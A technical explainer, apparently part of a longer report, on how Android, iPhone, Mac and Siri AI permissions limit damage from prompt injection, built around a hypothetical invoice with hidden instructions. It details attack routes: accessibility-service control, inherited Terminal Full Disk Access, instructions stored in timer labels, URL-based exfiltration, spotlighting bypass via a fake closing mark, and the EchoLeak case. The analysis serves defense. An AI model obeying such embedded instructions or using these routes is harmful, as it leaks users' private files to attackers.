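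Automation, the approval for each app and the handover at payment had all reached users by November 2026. Google had announced settings switches for individual apps, along with the new dashboard, for "later this year". It also said it was building new safeguards against prompt injection, but did not describe how they work or publish a success rate for attacks. Google's help pages mention a Gemini setting that turns automation on, but Singh found no such setting and had to ask Gemini to perform a task to find out whether his phone supported automation. His errands and Siddiqui's show that Gemini can complete ordinary orders, but not how it handles a page written by an attacker.

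Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android* describes a demonstration task for Google's planned features in which Gemini reads a course syllabus in Gmail and puts the required books into a shopping cart. A document from someone else determines what the assistant does in another app, so an attacker could also send a document that directs the assistant's actions.

### Accessibility services

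Android lets an accessibility service read the text and controls in other apps' windows and act on them, because screen readers need to do this in every app. The user turns the service on once in settings, after a warning about how much it can read and control. Any developer can build an accessibility service, so it is the obvious choice for an assistant that the phone's manufacturer did not preinstall.

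Storage rules don't stop such a service. If the accounting app displays the tax return, the service can read it from the screen while the file stays in the app's private directory. The service can also open the file picker and tap a document, producing a file grant that looks as though Alice chose it. It may also be able to press the button on a confirmation, in which case the confirmation offers little protection. Malicious apps have used accessibility access for years to approve their own permission requests.

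Android has added some limits on accessibility services. Since Android 13, a user who installs an app from outside an app store may have to lift an extra restriction before turning on its accessibility service. Since Android 14, an app can mark parts of its screen as sensitive, which hides them from services not declared as accessibility tools. An app can also require a fingerprint before it opens a document, which a service cannot supply by tapping.

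Google Play allows only apps designed to help people with disabilities to call themselves accessibility tools. Other apps must explain to Google and to the user why they need the accessibility API. Google Play also prohibits apps from using the API to plan and carry out actions autonomously, which rules out most general-purpose assistants. As with all-files access, these rules do not apply to apps that Alice installs from elsewhere.

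### Running the invoice test

In this example, the assistant has a grant for the invoice and no other storage permission. The tax return is in the accounting app's private directory, which the assistant could not reach even with all-files access.

| | AppFunctions | Gemini screen automation | Accessibility service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What else can it read?** | Whatever other apps' functions return | Whatever the apps Alice has allowed display | Almost anything on screen |
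| **What can it change?** | Whatever those functions can change | Whatever Alice could change in those apps | Almost anything Alice could change by tapping |
| **What can it send?** | Anything it can read, if some function sends data | Anything those apps let Alice send | Anything it can read, through almost any app |
| **Who decides?** | The device's list of callers, each app's developer, and Alice for each app where the new controls apply | Google's list, Alice for each app, and Alice again for purchases | Alice, once in settings |

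When Alice shares the invoice herself, the outcome with AppFunctions depends on which functions her apps' developers offer. The theft works if the accounting app returns whole documents and another app sends messages without asking her, but not if the accounting app returns only payment dates. The assistant can destroy the original only if it has a function that edits or deletes the file, or a result that came with write access to it.

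With screen automation, the attack would probably fail currently, because the accounting app would have to be on Google's list and Alice would have to allow Gemini to use it. The hidden text could still make Gemini fill a shopping cart, but Alice would see that at checkout. If Gemini gains working access to Word and Outlook and Alice has allowed it to use both, it could open a tax return she keeps in Word and email it without reaching a payment page.

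An accessibility service can act inside other apps without their developers' help. It can open the accounting app, read the return page by page, paste the text into a message and delete the original. A fingerprint check or a screen marked as sensitive might stop it, but only if the accounting app's developer added that protection.

The risk also changes when Alice asks for help with her paperwork and the assistant looks for documents itself. With only single-file grants, it could not find the invoice. But it could find it through a messaging app's search function, or use an accessibility service to open the conversation and read it there, even if Alice has never opened the message.

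## iPhone and Mac: how an app is given a file

Apple offers no iPhone permission like Android's all-files access, so an iPhone assistant depends on what the user gives it. A Mac assistant can have far more authority, because Apple has had to add limits to a traditional desktop without breaking software that relied on open access. How much harm the invoice can do on a Mac therefore depends on how the user installed and started the assistant, and on what she agreed to.

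### The iPhone's container and document picker

Every third-party iPhone app runs in a sandbox. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each app has its own home directory, which the system places at a random location during installation. Developers call this private area the app's container. The app can reach information outside its container only through services the system provides.

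Android separates apps by user ID, but all third-party iPhone apps run under a single account named "mobile", so the sandbox has to keep them apart. Entitlements determine which protected services and data an app may use. They are part of the app's digital signature, so the app cannot give itself a new one, regardless of what the model reads.

An invoice in the messaging app's container is therefore out of the assistant's reach until Alice shares it. If she has saved it to the phone's file storage, the assistant can ask for it through the document picker:

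1. The assistant asks the system to show the picker, and can suggest a file type and a starting folder.
2. Alice browses the phone's own storage, iCloud, or another storage service she has installed.
3. She taps the invoice, and the picker returns a security-scoped URL. This is an address that also carries permission to use the file it points to, outside the app's container.
4. The assistant tells the system that it is starting to use the file, opens it, and tells the system when it has finished.

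This address does the same job as Android's content address. It normally refers to the original document, so the assistant may be able to change the invoice as well as read it. A developer can request a copy from the picker instead. If the hidden text then made the assistant ruin the copy, Alice would still have the original.

To keep its access after closing, the app saves a bookmark, a small piece of data from which the system can later rebuild the address. In *iOS folder bookmarks*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explains that an ordinary bookmark is enough on the iPhone, but the Mac requires a security-scoped one. On either system, an assistant that saves a bookmark for every document accumulates access to files, as an Android assistant does when it keeps its grants.

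Alice can also choose a folder. The app can then read, change, add and remove files inside it, as Apple's *Providing access to directories* explains. As with a folder grant on Android, this includes subfolders and files added later. She can withdraw the permission in Settings, on a page that lists the apps with access to shared folders.

### Sandboxed apps on the Mac

Apple requires a sandbox for apps in the Mac App Store but not for software that developers distribute themselves. A sandboxed Mac app has a container, as on the iPhone, and gets other files mainly through the open panel, the window in which a user chooses a document. Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* explains that macOS displays the panel in a separate process and then extends the app's sandbox to include whatever the user selects. Dragging a file onto the app's icon in the Dock has the same effect.

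The developer decides in advance whether the app gets read-only or read/write access to selected files. An assistant that only summarises documents can use the read-only setting, so even a model that follows every instruction cannot overwrite the invoice. Android's picker gives both read and write access by default, so the Mac follows least privilege more closely if the developer chooses the right setting.

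Choosing one file can give an app access to others. If the developer has declared related file types, such as other formats of the same document, the app can open those related files too. Choosing a folder gives the app access to everything in it, including subfolders. Apps that work with music, films or photos can also request access to the standard folder for that material instead of asking about each file.

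A security-scoped bookmark lets an app keep access to a file beyond the current session. The app creates the bookmark while it has access and stores it. After a restart, it converts the bookmark back into an address and tells macOS that it is about to use the file. The developer can make the bookmark read-only even if the original access allowed writing.

Bookmarks can also pass access from one process to another, which would allow a split like the one in OpenSSH. The main app could pass the invoice to a helper that has no network access, and the helper could extract the text. This would contain an attack on the PDF-reading code, but the helper would return the hidden instructions with the rest of the text. To contain those, the model would have to run in the helper, and the helper would have to return something as narrow as a number.

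The sandbox can also block network access. Apple's *Enabling App Sandbox* lists a separate entitlement for network clients, and a sandboxed app cannot open outgoing connections without it. An assistant that runs its model locally could omit this entitlement, but one that sends prompts to a server needs it. The entitlement does not limit which servers the app contacts.

### When macOS asks first

Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) is the part of macOS that manages which apps may use sensitive data. It also covers apps that have no sandbox, so it is the main barrier between Alice's documents and an assistant she downloaded from a company's website. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* and *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) between them list the data that concerns a document assistant:

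- the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders;
- iCloud Drive, network drives and removable drives;
- photos, contacts, calendars and reminders;
- data that belongs to other apps.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026), a series of articles on a Mac website, tests these rules with a small unsandboxed app. When the app tries to list the contents of a protected folder, a system process intercepts the call and passes it to TCC. TCC first checks whether the app has Full Disk Access, a much broader permission. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on the app's permission for that folder. If the user has not yet decided whether to grant that permission, macOS asks her.

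If the user picks a folder in an open panel, the app can read the files inside without going through TCC, because macOS treats that choice as permission. Opening a document by double-clicking it, dragging it or choosing it from a list of recent files works the same way, as The Eclectic Light Company explains.

This kind of permission can be hard to see afterwards. *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access*, published by the Eclectic Light Company in April 2026, showed that an app could still get into a protected folder when the Privacy & Security settings listed its access as off. Such access may persist until the user runs a reset command and restarts the Mac, although the Eclectic Light Company has more often seen apps lose access too early. If Alice picks her Documents folder for one task in March, an unsandboxed assistant might still be able to search it in June while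 the settings page lists its access as off.

The list of protected places is also short. In tests on macOS 26.4, The Eclectic Light Company found no sign of protection for the other standard folders in a user's home folder, apart from separate controls on photos and app databases. If Alice keeps her tax return in a Taxes folder she made next to Documents, an unsandboxed assistant can probably open it without a permission prompt.

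### Full Disk Access

Full Disk Access removes most of these questions at once. An app cannot obtain it through its own code, so Alice has to turn it on in the Privacy & Security settings. When an app without the permission tries to read certain protected files, macOS refuses and adds the app to the Full Disk Access list with its switch off, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access*. The developer then only has to ask her to open that list and turn the switch on.

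On 2 October 2026, Apple warned that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding. It said the risk would grow as AI agents became more capable. According to the statement, reproduced in No Film School's *Here's Why Apple is Issuing a Warning*, the permission bypasses Apple's other controls so that backup apps can work. A backup program needs every file but has no reason to act on their contents, whereas an assistant with the same access reads text from strangers and may act on it.

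Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* names OpenClaw, Dots and Meta's Muse as agents that often encourage users to grant Full Disk Access. It also reports that Jason Aten, an Inc. columnist, found that Muse's Mac app had read his messages although he thought he had refused, and that Meta replied that he must have opted in. Whichever account is right, a user who turns on Full Disk Access so that an agent can sort her documents also gives it access to her messages.

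Full Disk Access still has limits. According to The Eclectic Light Company, it does not override a file's ordinary account permissions, so an assistant running under Alice's account cannot open a file that only her husband's account may read. macOS 27 (Golden Gate) also moved the database that holds a user's TCC choices. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a researcher who welcomed the move because an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer edit those choices. A developer reports in *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27* that an app with the permission can't even read the database at its old location.

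Apple is testing narrower permissions in macOS 27.3. In the second beta, users can restrict an app to chosen apps or folders and require it to ask each time, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). An indicator also appears when one app controls another through a new setting, System & App Protection Override. Some early testers found it annoying for programs they had already approved.

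These changes would help with the invoice, because an assistant limited to a Paperwork folder could not search Alice's mail. But they apply only to new requests, so an assistant that already has Full Disk Access keeps it. Developers of backup and assistive software can also ask Apple to preserve the old behaviour for new installations. The update was still in its third beta, and appgefahren's *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 ist da* predicted that the final version would arrive the following month.

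### Reading and acting through other apps

Three more permissions can expose the tax return without the assistant opening the file:

- **Accessibility** lets an app read and operate the controls in other apps' windows, much like an Android accessibility service.
- **Screen Recording** lets it capture what other apps display.
- **Automation** lets it send commands to another app.

Apple requires the user's consent for Accessibility and Automation to help prevent apps from using them to bypass its other protections. Once Alice agrees, an assistant can bypass those protections. With Accessibility, it could open the return in her accounting program and read the figures from the window. It might also use an open panel to select a file, and macOS could treat the selection as hers.

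Screen Recording lets an assistant capture a tax return that Alice has open, but does not by itself let it click or type. If the model runs on a server, the picture leaves the Mac. With Automation, the assistant could tell a mail program to attach a document and send it. The mail program would then be the confused deputy, using its own access to carry out a request that came from the invoice.

### Other apps' containers

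From macOS 14 until recently, an unsandboxed Mac app could open files in other apps' sandbox containers if the user agreed to a system prompt. Agreeing once let the app open files in any app's container until it quit, which could expose far more than the document the user had in mind.

macOS 27 removed that prompt for containers belonging to other developers and refuses access by default. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* quotes the change from Apple's release notes, which add that users can manage this access in the Privacy & Security settings. Some of Apple's own documentation still describes the old prompt.

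This is an improvement for an assistant because an injected instruction can no longer bring up a system prompt in the middle of a task, when Alice is most likely to approve it. The model can still generate a message directing her to allow the access in Settings, but she has more time to wonder why an invoice would require it.

The new rule applies only between apps from different developers, whom macOS identifies by the Team ID in each app's signature. If a company publishes a messaging app and an assistant under the same Team ID, the rule does not further restrict access between them.

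It also leaves out programs that have no container. Unsandboxed apps usually keep their data in a folder called Application Support. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a researcher who found that macOS 27 extends container-style protection to some of these folders, using a list of apps built into a system program. Terminal could not open Firefox's profile folder but could open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. Apple can apparently update the list through XProtect, its system for distributing security data. For now, whether an accounting program's files are protected may depend on whether Apple has listed it.

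### An agent started from Terminal

TCC has to determine which app a request belongs to. This is easy for an app that Alice opens from the Dock, but many agents are command-line tools, which have no window of their own. She starts them by typing in Terminal, the Mac's standard program for text commands.

macOS follows what The Eclectic Light Company calls an attribution chain, from the process that made the request back to the graphical app responsible for it. For most tools started from Terminal, the chain ends at Terminal, and TCC applies Terminal's permissions.

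Suppose Alice gave Terminal Full Disk Access two years ago so that a backup script would work. Today she installs a command-line assistant, starts it from Terminal and asks for the total on the invoice. The hidden text makes the assistant open her Documents folder and read her tax return. TCC attributes the request to Terminal, which has Full Disk Access, and allows it. Alice sees no prompt and has never decided whether this assistant may read her files. It can read them only because she started it from Terminal, which is a clear case of ambient authority.

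The same thing happens with narrower permissions. If the assistant requests access to the Documents folder and Alice agrees, the permission applies to Terminal, so the next tool she starts there can read the folder too. She can avoid this by running the assistant from a second terminal program that she has given no permissions. Some agent makers also add their own sandbox around the commands their tools run.

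macOS does not always attribute a tool's file access to the app that launched it. In *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, a developer using the Claude agent inside Xcode, Apple's programming environment, found TCC entries under the agent's own file path. This is better for least privilege, because the agent's permissions are separate from Xcode's. But Apple's command for resetting permissions did not work on them, apparently because the command requires an app identifier and the agent has only a path.

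The new container rules also work poorly for tools without such an identifier. According to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, Apple's stopgap is to give these tools temporary Full Disk Access. During that time, a tool that needs only one app's data would have access to nearly everything on the disk.

### The mark on downloaded files

macOS already has a provenance mark, meaning a label that records which application or network source a file came from. When a browser, a mail program or many messaging apps save a file from the internet, macOS attaches an attribute named com.apple.quarantine. It is stored alongside the file's contents and normally records the time and the app that saved the file. It can also point to a separate record that may include the web address.

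Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks downloaded software, uses this mark. When Alice first opens a downloaded program, Gatekeeper checks the developer's signature and whether Apple has scanned the program for malware, then asks her to confirm that she wants to open it. A PDF invoice can carry the same mark and still open normally in a PDF viewer, because it is not a program. Gatekeeper was built to stop hostile code, so it does not look for the instructions in the invoice, which are ordinary text.

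An assistant that can open the invoice can generally read the mark too. As on Android, the assistant's developer could use the mark to switch off sending, but macOS does not do this automatically.

The mark would also be an unreliable basis for such a rule. Many command-line download tools never add it, and a program running under Alice's account can remove it from her files, so a file from a stranger may carry no mark. Sandboxed apps may put it on documents they create themselves, so a letter Alice wrote could look suspicious. Like Android's owner field, the mark does not identify the invoice's author.

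### Running the invoice test

In this example, Alice has saved the invoice in Downloads and her tax return in Documents. Each sandboxed assistant can access one file she picked and has no earlier bookmarks. The third assistant is an unsandboxed Mac app with Full Disk Access. None of the three has permission to control other apps.

| | Sandboxed iPhone assistant | Sandboxed Mac assistant | Unsandboxed Mac assistant with Full Disk Access |
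|---|---|---|---|
| **What else can it read?** | Its own data | Its own data, and related files if the developer declared them | Nearly everything Alice's account can read, including mail and messages |
| **What can it change?** | The invoice, unless it took a copy | The invoice, if the developer chose read/write access | Nearly everything Alice's account can change |
| **What can it send?** | The invoice and its own data | The same, if it has the network entitlement | Anything it can read |
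| **Who decides on file access?** | Alice, for each file | Alice, for each file | Alice, once in Settings |

When Alice supplies the invoice herself, neither sandboxed assistant can open the tax return. The hidden text can still make them request it through a file picker, but she can refuse. The assistant with Full Disk Access can find the return, upload it and overwrite the original without a macOS permission prompt. If she uses Time Machine, Apple's backup system, she may be able to recover the original because the backups are read-only, but she can't get back the copy sent to the stranger.

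When Alice asks for help with her paperwork and leaves the assistant to look for documents, the sandboxed assistants can find the invoice only if she has granted them access to its folder. The assistant with Full Disk Access can find the invoice in Downloads. That assistant can also read Alice's messages, so an attacker may be able to get text to it just by sending her a message, even if she never opens it.

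An unsandboxed assistant without Full Disk Access is an intermediate case. macOS asks Alice for permission before the assistant first opens Downloads or Documents, and she has good reason to agree because she has just requested help with her paperwork. If she does, her approval covers the whole folder, so macOS doesn't ask again when the assistant later follows an instruction in the invoice to open her tax return.

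## Siri AI: actions in apps and confirmation by risk

An iPhone assistant from an outside developer can open the invoice only after Alice gives it the file. Siri AI, the assistant built into version 27 of Apple's operating systems, seldom needs a file picker because apps give it their content in advance and offer it actions to carry out. Apple limits it mainly by checking each action just before it runs, and by asking Alice first if the action looks risky.

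### What Siri AI can reach

A layer Apple calls the system orchestrator connects Siri AI's models to an index of the user's content, the information on the screen, and tools that act inside apps, according to Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*. The models run on the device, but requests too complex for the device go to Private Cloud Compute servers, which Apple says keep no user data.

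Apps add their own content to the index. According to Apple, a developer describes an app's content as entities, each of which is one item, such as a mail message, a calendar event or a photo. WWDC Notes' *Build intelligent Siri experiences with app schemas*, a set of notes on an Apple conference session, describes how a developer can add these entities to a system-wide index. Siri AI searches the index by meaning, so Alice can ask for "the letter about my rebate" without remembering its wording.

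An index entry can expose data that an app's container protects. If the accounting app's developer adds the text of each tax return to the index, Siri AI can find and use that text. The developer decides whether to add it, probably long before any invoice arrives.

Apple's own apps also take part, including Mail, Messages, Notes, Photos, Safari, Files, Finder and Preview, according to ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026), so a PDF that Alice selects or opens can become part of a request. *Siri AI fehlt in der EU auch mit iOS 27.2* reports that in iOS 27.2, Siri AI can also use voicemails and photos in messages, and can refer to earlier conversations. The same update has a redesigned settings page where Alice chooses which apps Siri may use. This setting applies to a whole app, whereas a file grant can cover a single document.

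Siri AI acts by calling app intents. An app intent is one operation that an app offers to the system, much like an Android app function. Many intents follow a schema, Apple's standard description of a common operation and its inputs. Apple's *App schema domains* groups the schemas by subject, including files, mail, maps and messages. The mail group covers archiving and deleting, and one of Apple's sample requests is "Delete emails from Julian."

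Apple is expanding what Siri AI can do in apps. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Apple opened a preview in which any developer can offer Siri AI custom actions and skills that combine several steps. Apple plans to accept these apps in the App Store from spring. In the test version of iOS 27.3, Siri AI can also organise documents in Files, delete selected browsing history and recall a message that was just sent, according to Buzzarena's *iOS 27.3*.

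Siri AI keeps all this access for every task. Even when Alice asks only for the total on an invoice, it can search her mail and call her messaging app. Its authority is therefore ambient in the sense Miller and colleagues describe.

### A stranger's text and private messages in one request

Suppose Alice opens PDFs from two suppliers and asks Siri AI which one charges less, and whether either promised her a discount in a message. Siri AI has to read both PDFs and search her messages to answer, so the model receives the suppliers' text and her private conversations in the same context. The model also has tools that can send a message, so all three conditions for data theft are present: untrusted text, private data and a way to send that data out. Hidden instructions in one of the PDFs could cause the model to send Alice's conversations to an attacker.

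Comparing the PDFs without searching Alice's messages would be somewhat safer. The hidden text could still make the model start a search, but a check might flag that search as unrelated to her request. In the combined request, she asks for the search herself, so it wouldn't look unusual.

Apple's demonstration in June 2026 had the same elements. As Scientific American describes it, a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri took the match schedule from the internet, searched the presenter's message history for a mention of coconut cookies, wrote an invitation and prepared to send it to a group chat. An attacker who controlled the web page could have tried to influence every later step.

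This kind of attack has already worked against another company's assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw they named EchoLeak. An attacker could send one email containing instructions, and Copilot would follow them later, when the recipient asked about something unrelated. The stolen data would leave through an image that the software loaded automatically, without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it.

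In Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session for developers, an Apple engineer gives a malicious document as an example of the risk. In its published summary of the session, Apple says it treats untrusted content as data, not as instructions. That is the right aim, but the model can't enforce it alone, so Apple also needs checks outside the model.

### Data poisoning and action poisoning

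Apple's *Secure your app*, a conference session on protecting apps that use language models, divides the effects of an injection into two kinds. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the inputs to an action. For example, a user asks to send a message to her mother, and the injected text replaces the mother's address with the attacker's. In action poisoning, the attacker changes which action the model takes. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the model instead opens a web page whose URL contains the email's text.

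Hidden text in an invoice can change an action Alice requested or trigger one she didn't. If she asks Siri AI to forward the invoice to her accountant, the text might substitute another recipient. If she asks only for the total, the text might make the model search for her tax return and send it.

Data poisoning is probably harder for her to catch. She has just asked to send a message, so she expects to be asked about sending one, and only the recipient's name is wrong. A request to send her tax return when she asked for a total would look out of place.

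### How the system decides whether to ask

When the model wants to use an intent, Apple describes the following steps:

1. The model chooses an intent and fills in its inputs.
2. Before the intent runs, the system passes the intent's risk data to a risk evaluation component. This data is fixed in advance and reflects what the intent can do, such as delete something.
3. The component combines the risk data with the current state of the system.
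4. If it rates the overall risk as high, the system asks Alice to confirm.
5. If she agrees, the intent runs. If she refuses, the system blocks the call, and the app never receives it.

The risk data comes from the schema. An intent that deletes photos adopts Apple's schema for that action and inherits its rating as destructive. Apple also treats any intent that could send data out as risky, along with some that update shared content. Developers don't have to assess the danger or write any code for this. The invoice can't alter the rating because the rating is stored outside the model.

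Android's AppFunctions checks whether the assistant may call the app. Apple's check also depends on what the call would do, so it can let Siri AI read a message without confirmation but require confirmation before sending one. This is an improvement because Alice can allow Siri to use her messaging app without approving every later message in advance.

But the check doesn't guarantee a prompt. Apple says only that the system is more likely to ask the user to confirm high-risk actions. It hasn't explained which facts about the current state affect this decision, or by how much. The examples suggest that outside text in the context is one of them. If so, an action that normally runs without a prompt might need one after Siri AI has read the invoice.

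Apple gave this explanation in June, five months before it opened Siri AI to actions that developers design themselves. It said that every intent has risk data, but explained how an intent gets that data only for intents that adopt a schema, which leaves open how custom actions get theirs. An answer to a developer in Apple Developer Forums' *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* says that the system triggers confirmations and authentication by itself, and that developers can also configure them for certain situations.

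Apple prefers deterministic measures, which work the same way every time, as a baseline because developers can audit them and reason about their guarantees. A probabilistic measure reduces the chance of a successful attack but depends on how the model responds. Siri AI uses both, and confirmations are the deterministic part. Once the system asks for confirmation, the call cannot go ahead until Alice answers. It is far less certain that she will give the right answer, because people often approve prompts without reading them.

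### The timer that stores an instruction

Apple uses the example of setting a timer to show how a harmless action can set up a later attack. Setting a timer deletes nothing, sends nothing and costs nothing, so it seems to need no confirmation.

Apple's schema for creating a timer has an optional label, and the label can contain any text. The model fills it in. Applied to the invoice, the attack goes like this:

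1. Alice asks Siri AI for the total. The hidden text makes the model create a timer as well, and put an instruction in its label, such as one to forward her tax return to a stranger.
2. The system considers only that timers are harmless, and creates this one without asking.
3. Later, Alice asks which timers are running. Siri AI reads the list, and the attacker's instruction enters the new context with it.

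The second request looks safe because Alice has opened no file from outside and asked only about her own timers. A check that looked only for an open document or web page would find neither, even though the attacker wrote part of what the model is reading.

Apple's system uses context to decide whether to ask for confirmation. It can create a timer right after Alice asks for one, but may require confirmation if the model has read a stranger's document first. This catches the attack before the instruction is stored in the timer's label. If the system misses the attack at that point, another check has to flag the label when Siri AI reads it back.

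Like a timer label, a file name can hold a hidden instruction, and Apple has a schema for renaming files. Reminders, notes and calendar event titles can hold hidden instructions too. Siri AI can also refer to earlier conversations, which might let text from a poisoned conversation into a later one. Apple's approach has to account for every action that can save text the model may read again, including actions that outside developers create.

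### Requiring the user to unlock the phone

Siri AI can respond while the phone is locked, which is useful when Alice is driving but also means that someone who picks up her phone can speak to it. Each intent therefore has an authentication policy. Apple's *IntentAuthenticationPolicy* lists three:

- always allowed, even on a locked device;
- requires authentication;
- requires the person to unlock the particular device that runs the intent.

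The third policy could matter when Alice makes a request on one device and another carries it out.

Each schema has a default policy based on how sensitive its data and actions are. The developer can make the policy stricter but not weaker. For example, if the schema for deleting photos requires authentication and a developer tries to allow deletion on a locked phone, the app does not build, and the error message gives the weakest policy Apple permits. For a custom intent, which has no schema, the developer sets the policy explicitly.

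The authentication requirement is a firm rule that doesn't depend on the model. It protects against someone else holding the phone but does little against the hidden text in the invoice. Alice has normally unlocked her phone before she asks about a document, so the requirement is already met when the hidden text reaches the model.

### Apps that run their own agent

A developer can also build an agent inside an app with Apple's Foundation Models framework, which gives the app access to language models. The developer then writes the security checks. Apple demonstrates these checks with Loose Leaf, a fictional social network for tea drinkers whose agent plans tea parties. The agent reads the user's calendar and a feed of friends' posts, and can order tea and post publicly.

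Apple first sorts the agent's inputs by trust and its actions by the harm they can do. The calendar and the feed are untrusted because anyone can send the user an invitation and a "friend" can post anything. Ordering tea can lose the user money, and a public post can leak her data. Apple then places checks at two points.

The first check, called onToolCall, runs after the model generates a tool call and before the tool starts. If the developer's code raises an error during this check, the tool never runs. In Apple's example, the code prompts the user to confirm every order of tea and raises an error if the user refuses. Every tool call passes through onToolCall, so the developer can't forget to add the check to a particular tool.

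Apple's sample code requires confirmation only for the tool that orders tea and lets every other tool run. The posting tool therefore runs without confirmation, although Apple has just identified it as a way to leak data. A safer version would list the tools that may run freely and stop all the others, as the OpenSSH monitor does with its table of permitted requests. A tool that the developer adds later would then need approval until someone adds it to the list.

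The other check, historyTransform, changes the text before the model reads it. Apple uses it for spotlighting and redaction. Spotlighting puts marks around text from an untrusted source to show the model where that text begins and ends. Redaction replaces sensitive details, such as personal information in past orders, with a placeholder. The changes last for only one reading, so the code must reapply them each time or store them in the session by another method.

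Apple classes spotlighting as probabilistic because an attacker can write text that cancels its effect. A hidden passage might include a copy of the closing mark, followed by a fake user instruction. Redaction is stronger where it works, since the model can't leak a bank account number it never receives. But the code removes only what it detects as sensitive, so it may find the account number on a tax return and miss a sentence about Alice's medical expenses.

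With these hooks, the developer of an invoice assistant could write onToolCall code that refuses every call to a tool that sends data once the session contains text from a PDF. This would be better than a confirmation because it would stop the theft without asking Alice anything, even if the model fully followed the hidden text. But the assistant also couldn't forward the invoice to her accountant, so she would have to do that herself or start a new session.

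The hooks apply only to the agent the developer builds. When Siri AI calls the same app's intents, the developer has to rely on the system's risk evaluation and on any confirmation written into the intent.

### What Apple has not published

Apple has not released a measured success rate for attacks on Siri AI, so outsiders can't compare it with the result Anthropic reported for Claude Code. Apple also hasn't published each schema's risk rating or the risk level that triggers a confirmation. Developers therefore can't predict whether a particular photo deletion will require confirmation, even though they know that deleting photos counts as destructive.

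In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions* on the Apple Developer Forums, a developer asked whether an intent can declare its own risk level and whether Siri AI keeps an audit trail that an app could use to show the user what the assistant had done and when. An Apple engineer replied that the session was about a different framework and suggested asking in the main forums. Without an audit trail, Alice might have trouble finding out that Siri AI had created a strange timer after reading her invoice.

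There is also little independent evidence. When Apple introduced Siri AI in June, Scientific American noted that no outside researchers had tested it in real use. According to Fox News, researchers at RSAC reported that their attacks succeeded in 76 of 100 tests on an earlier on-device Apple model, which Apple has since hardened. That result is weak evidence about Siri AI, which has different models and the checks described above. Apple calls indirect prompt injection an active area of research and advises developers to reduce the risk, as its own design does.

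### Running the invoice test

In this example, Alice's accounting app has added her tax return to the index, and her mail and messaging apps offer intents for sending. The second assistant is an agent inside an invoice app. The app's developer blocks all sending after the agent reads a PDF.

| | Siri AI | An app's own agent with a block on sending |
|---|---|---|
| **What else can it read?** | Indexed content, mail, messages and whatever is on screen, from the apps Alice allows | The app's own data and files Alice has granted it |
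| **What can it change?** | Whatever those apps' intents can change | Whatever its tools can change |
| **What can it send?** | Anything it can read, if an app offers a way to send it | Nothing through its tools, once it has read a PDF |
| **Who decides on each action?** | The system's risk evaluation, then Alice if the risk is high | The developer's code, before every tool call |

When Alice opens the invoice and asks for the total, the hidden text can probably make Siri AI find the tax return without asking her to confirm, because searching doesn't delete or send anything. Apple treats actions like sending the return as risky, so Alice should see a confirmation. If it names a stranger and she reads it, the theft fails. The attacker might have more success with a less obvious way of sending the data, such as opening a web page whose address contains figures from the return. Apple gives this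 as an example of action poisoning, but hasn't explained how its system rates the risk of opening a page.

Siri AI can destroy the original return through the accounting app's intents only if those intents can edit or delete returns. In that case, the destructive rating makes a confirmation likely.

The app's own agent cannot search the index for the tax return or send anything to the stranger. But the developer blocked only sending, so the agent could still damage the invoice if one of its tools can write to the file.

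The attack is easier to start when Alice asks for help with her paperwork and lets Siri AI look for the documents. Siri AI can find the invoice in her mail or messages even if she has never opened it, much as Copilot did in the EchoLeak case, so a stranger needs only her address to start the attack. A third-party iPhone assistant that relies on the document picker would never have seen the file.

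### Which companies may have this access

Apple and the European Commission also disagree over whether a rival assistant must get the same access to Alice's data and apps as Siri AI, and what protections Apple may insist on. The Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Union's competition law for the largest digital platforms, which requires Apple to let rivals' products work with its systems.

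On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it would not offer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union when iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 came out. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that regulators' reading of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) would give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a user's device, including the ability to read and send messages, open files and make purchases without the user's ongoing oversight. Apple noted that attackers can hijack such systems to steal data. It had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let other assistants safely use the same capabilities as Siri AI. It had also proposed launching Siri AI while introducing the intermediary over 18 months. According to Apple, the European Commission rejected every proposal.

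The Commission responded the next day. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from launching new products and that the decision was Apple's alone, as Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026) reports. He said Apple failed to develop a way for rivals to connect that met European privacy and security standards, and asked for an exemption instead. The exemption would have lasted at least 18 months, he said, according to a Reuters report quoted in OSnews' *Once again, Apple blatantly lies about the EU's DMA*. Regnier said this was not an option because other assistants would not have had an equal chance with iPhone users. Apple seems to describe the same proposal as a gradual introduction.

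The Trusted System Agent would be a broker, as in OpenSSH and the file picker. A rival assistant would ask it for information and receive some of what it needs without full access to the data. But the Financial Times, quoted by Gruber of the weblog Daring Fireball, reported on 1 July that Apple had not yet built it. Apple had proposed the idea in November 2025 and wanted assurances from the Commission before starting work. A Commission official told the newspaper that Apple had offered little beyond the general concept and had concentrated on getting permission to delay.

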